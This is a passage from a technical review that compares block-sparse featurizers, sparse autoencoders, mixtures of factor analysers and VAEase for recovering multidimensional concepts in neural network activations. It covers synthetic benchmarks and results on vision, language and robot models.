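x ≈ z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … ,

where D₁ holds the atoms of the first block and z₁ is its list of b coefficients. Only a few blocks are active at once. Within an active block, all coefficients can vary freely and can be negative.

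The usual encoder computes the coefficients for every block and keeps the k blocks whose coefficients have the largest Euclidean norm. For example, a block with coefficients (3, −4) has norm 5 and is more likely to be kept than one with coefficients (0.3, 0.4), which has norm 0.5. The norm measures how strongly a concept is present, and the relative sizes and signs of the coefficients show where the activation lies within that concept. If a block represents the days of the week as a ring, it could be active for every day, with its two coefficients showing which day it is.

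*Structuring Sparsity* tests three versions:

- The vanilla version learns the encoder and the atoms separately.
- The Grassmannian version keeps the atoms in each block perpendicular and uses them for encoding too.
- The group-lasso version shortens every block's list of coefficients by a threshold and switches off blocks that reach zero. With a threshold of 1, the coefficients (3, −4) become (2.4, −3.2).

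The rule follows from a simple probabilistic model. Suppose each block is usually off, and when on, it is equally likely to be anywhere within a ball in its own flat space. If the noise is Gaussian, the most probable code minimises

½‖x − zD‖² + λ × (number of active blocks).

A block incurs the same penalty wherever the activation lies within it. An SAE whose penalty counts active atoms instead incurs up to three times as much to represent a three-dimensional concept faithfully. It can reduce the penalty by covering each patch with one atom, which is how *Structuring Sparsity* explains tiling.

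Grouping also makes the support shorter to describe. Choosing 16 of 8,192 blocks takes about 164 bits. If each block has four atoms, choosing those 64 atoms individually from all 32,768 takes about 664 bits.

### Recovering known manifolds

*Structuring Sparsity* first tested BSFs on synthetic data, in which each point was the sum of points on four of 128 known line segments and curved sets. The score was the share of each set's variance that its best-matching block reconstructed (R²). The three BSFs scored between 0.93 and 0.97. A TopK SAE scored 0.53, even though it could use as many atoms for each set as the set's span had dimensions. The MFA scored 0.38.

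This test favours BSFs because the data follow their assumptions, and the scores come from each method's best settings. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, ran a similar test with fixed settings and obtained a lower score for the Grassmannian version:

| Method | Sets active independently | Correlated sets |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single atoms | 0.36 | 0.36 |
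| SAE, atoms grouped after training | 0.60–0.65 | 0.41–0.59 |
| BSF | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The BSF still did best, but grouping an SAE's atoms after training recovered much of the difference when the sets were independent. Grouping worked less well when different sets tended to occur together, as real concepts often do. This fits the difficulty Bhalla and colleagues had with Ising grouping when atoms took part in several concepts.

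Jerpelea and Ananthram also found that BSFs often split one curved set between two blocks. The two blocks were usually nearly perpendicular, so each represented different directions of the same set. In ten training runs, line segments, helices and tori almost always ended up in one block, while the results for other shapes varied from run to run.

Changing the number of blocks from 128 to 512 did not solve the problem. Allowing more active blocks made it worse. With eight active instead of the correct four, every set was split. This is a serious practical weakness because nobody knows the correct number of active blocks for a trained network.

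The proposed remedy, Tournament Top-K, goes through the blocks from longest to shortest and skips any block whose directions overlap too much with one it has already accepted. When two blocks share a concept, only one can be active for a given point, so each has to learn the whole concept. Their overlap grows until it passes a second threshold, after which the block that has won more often permanently excludes the other. On the correlated data, this raised the share of well-recovered sets from 77% to 90%.

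The opposite error also occurred, with some three-dimensional blocks absorbing as many as three unrelated line segments. Mixing block sizes should help, but Jerpelea and Ananthram tried four ways of training such a mixture and all failed, because concepts settled into blocks of the wrong size early on. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* instead uses a penalty that discourages each block from using more dimensions than it needs. The paper proves that the best solution recovers a concept's subspace in a single block, but training may not reach that solution.

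### Blocks in vision models

The clearest result on a real network comes from InceptionV1, an older image classifier with neurons that respond to curves. Each of these neurons, and each SAE atom, responds to a narrow range of orientations, but one 16-dimensional BSF block stayed active for all orientations and represented them as a connected loop.

The loop does not lie in a single plane. About 59% of its variance is in a component that follows the curve's orientation once around the circle, 18% is in one that goes round twice, and 12% is in one that goes round three times. When the researchers replaced everything except the first component with random noise of the same strength, the second and third almost disappeared, so they are unlikely to be artefacts of the method.

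The researchers searched DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels, for blocks that tracked lighting. They rendered 12 objects under a moving virtual sun and found one block that tracked brightness and another that tracked cast shadows, regardless of the object. In the image generator SDXL, moving within a "pretzel" block changed the shape of the generated pretzels. This is a promising demonstration of steering along a curved set, but the evidence consists only of example images, with no score for how well the steering worked.

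In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun say that most DINOv3 concepts have two to four dimensions, but that number depends heavily on the measure. It comes from the stable rank, which divides the total variation by the variation along the strongest direction, so one strong direction makes it low. The effective rank, another measure, was about 10 in 16-dimensional blocks for both the vanilla and Grassmannian versions. Some of those dimensions may belong to unrelated concepts that share a block.

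A separate analysis measured how many bits are needed to describe DINOv3's activations to a given accuracy. The Grassmannian version needed the fewest bits with blocks of two to four atoms, and the vanilla version with blocks of one (no grouping) to three. Grouping can therefore shorten the description, but the gain depends on the version and the settings.

Jerpelea and Ananthram also trained BSFs on DINOv3 and CLIP, a model that connects images with text. Most of the concepts they tested were split among several blocks, and they had to remove quite a few blocks together to see the effect on a concept. The splitting they found in their synthetic tests therefore seems to occur in real models too.

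### One region or a sum of parts

The MFA scored low on the synthetic data because it treats each point as coming from one region, while every point in that test was a sum of four parts. There are about 10.7 million ways to choose four sets out of 128, far too many to give each combination its own region.

Responsibilities do not solve this problem because they sum to 1, so the model averages the parts' contributions instead of adding them. If one part contributes (1, 0) and another contributes (0, 1), their sum is (1, 1), but averaging them with equal responsibilities gives (0.5, 0.5). When *Structuring Sparsity* kept the MFA's local subspaces but added their contributions, the score rose from 0.38 to 0.88. The subspaces were therefore useful, and most of the failure came from how they were combined.

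The difference grows quickly with the number of independent parts. Suppose each point is the sum of points on ten circles in perpendicular planes, and each region covers an eighth of each circle. An MFA would need 8¹⁰ regions, about 1.1 billion, whereas a BSF needs ten blocks of two atoms.

In the opposite case, the data form separate clusters with unrelated directions of variation. An MFA needs only one region per cluster, and its rule correctly prevents combining regions. A BSF could give each cluster a block, with an extra atom for the centroid, but it could also combine blocks from different clusters.

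Real language-model activations seem to lie between these extremes. At layer 18 of Gemma, an MFA with one region per activation was about as accurate as an SAE, so the combinations that occur must be much less varied than in the synthetic test. But the MFA also had many neighbouring regions with a common theme, as would be expected if it were tiling a sum of several parts.

*Structuring Sparsity* suggests that BSFs may not suit language or video without changes, partly because activations there also have structure over time. But robot control also has a time dimension, and *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) found that BSFs captured the geometry of robot-control models, including features for a robot's own position and its progress through a task, better than single directions did.

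### A variable number of active dimensions

MFAs and BSFs fix the number of dimensions in each region or block before training. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced VAEase, which adapts the number to each input. VAEase modifies the variational autoencoder (VAE), a network whose encoder gives each entry of the code a mean and a standard deviation, σ, and draws a random value from a distribution with that mean and standard deviation.

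Training pushes σ towards 0 for entries that carry necessary information and towards 1 for the rest, which then contain only noise. In an ordinary VAE, the decoder has difficulty distinguishing the two and usually learns to ignore an entry for all inputs or for none, so the same entries stay active everywhere. VAEase multiplies each random value by 1 − σ before decoding, which leaves useful entries almost unchanged and sets noisy ones to zero for the current input only.

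Lu and colleagues prove that, as the noise approaches zero, the best solution reconstructs the data almost perfectly and uses as many active entries as the local manifold has dimensions. The theorem applies to a union of manifolds, where each point lies on one of them, but does not cover separating a sum into its parts. It also requires each manifold to be a smoothly deformed copy of flat space, which excludes a closed ring such as the one formed by the days of the week.

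The experiments fit the theorem well. The table gives the number of entries that each method used across a whole manifold:

| Method | Three flat sets (true dimensions 4, 4, 4) | Four curved sets (true dimensions 5, 5, 10, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| VAEase | 5, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 11, 11 |
| TopK SAE | 10, 10, 7 | 10, 12, 18, 19 |
| Ordinary VAE | 13, 13, 13 | 17, 21, 20, 19 |

The TopK SAE activated only four entries at a time on the flat sets, but these differed between points in the same set. The number of entries it used across a set therefore exceeded the set's true dimension, although a fixed group of entries would have been enough.

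On activations from a small Pythia language model, VAEase had a reconstruction error of 39.5 with an average of 22.5 active entries, while the TopK SAE had an error of 45.1 with 30 active entries. VAEase also did better on text embeddings of Yelp reviews. Lu and colleagues did not test whether people could interpret the entries. With the linear decoder used for language-model activations, VAEase is still one global dictionary. With a nonlinear decoder, an entry has no fixed direction, so it can follow a curved set but cannot serve as an ordinary atom.

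### How the methods compare

| Method | Assumption | What it recovers | Main costs | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | A sum of a few atoms | The activation, with curved concepts often diluted across many atoms | Atoms need regrouping after training | Language, vision and Earth embeddings |
| MFA | One region per activation | A region and a position within it | Many columns, no sharing, poor fit to unfamiliar data | Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B |
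| BSF | A sum of points in a few small subspaces | Which concepts are present and a position within each | Block size and sparsity need choosing, and concepts can split or merge | Vision models, an image generator and robot models |
| VAEase | One manifold per input | The number of local dimensions and the entries that describe them | No grouping of entries into concepts, and unknown interpretability | Synthetic data, small images, Pythia activations and text embeddings |

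The studies of MFAs, BSFs and VAEase did not use AlphaEarth or any other Earth embeddings, and no one seems to have published a test of these methods on such embeddings. Benson and colleagues used ordinary SAEs, as did Young and Keshav, and *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) used them on embeddings computed from location. The regional profiles in Rahman and colleagues' enhanced dictionary are a little like a coarse MFA, but the regions are areas on a map, so two similar wheat fields in different regions would get different profiles.

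Comparing the methods on AlphaEarth would take little compute, since its vectors have only 64 entries. Each method's dictionary could have about 1,024 columns, the size of the SAEs that Benson and colleagues trained. That would allow a BSF with 256 blocks of four atoms, four of them active at a time, or an MFA with 93 regions of ten axes. If the MFA explained the small differences between similar embeddings much better than the other two methods, AlphaEarth's local directions would probably have little in common between regions. If the BSF did better, those directions would more likely come from a shared list of concepts, each with a few dimensions.
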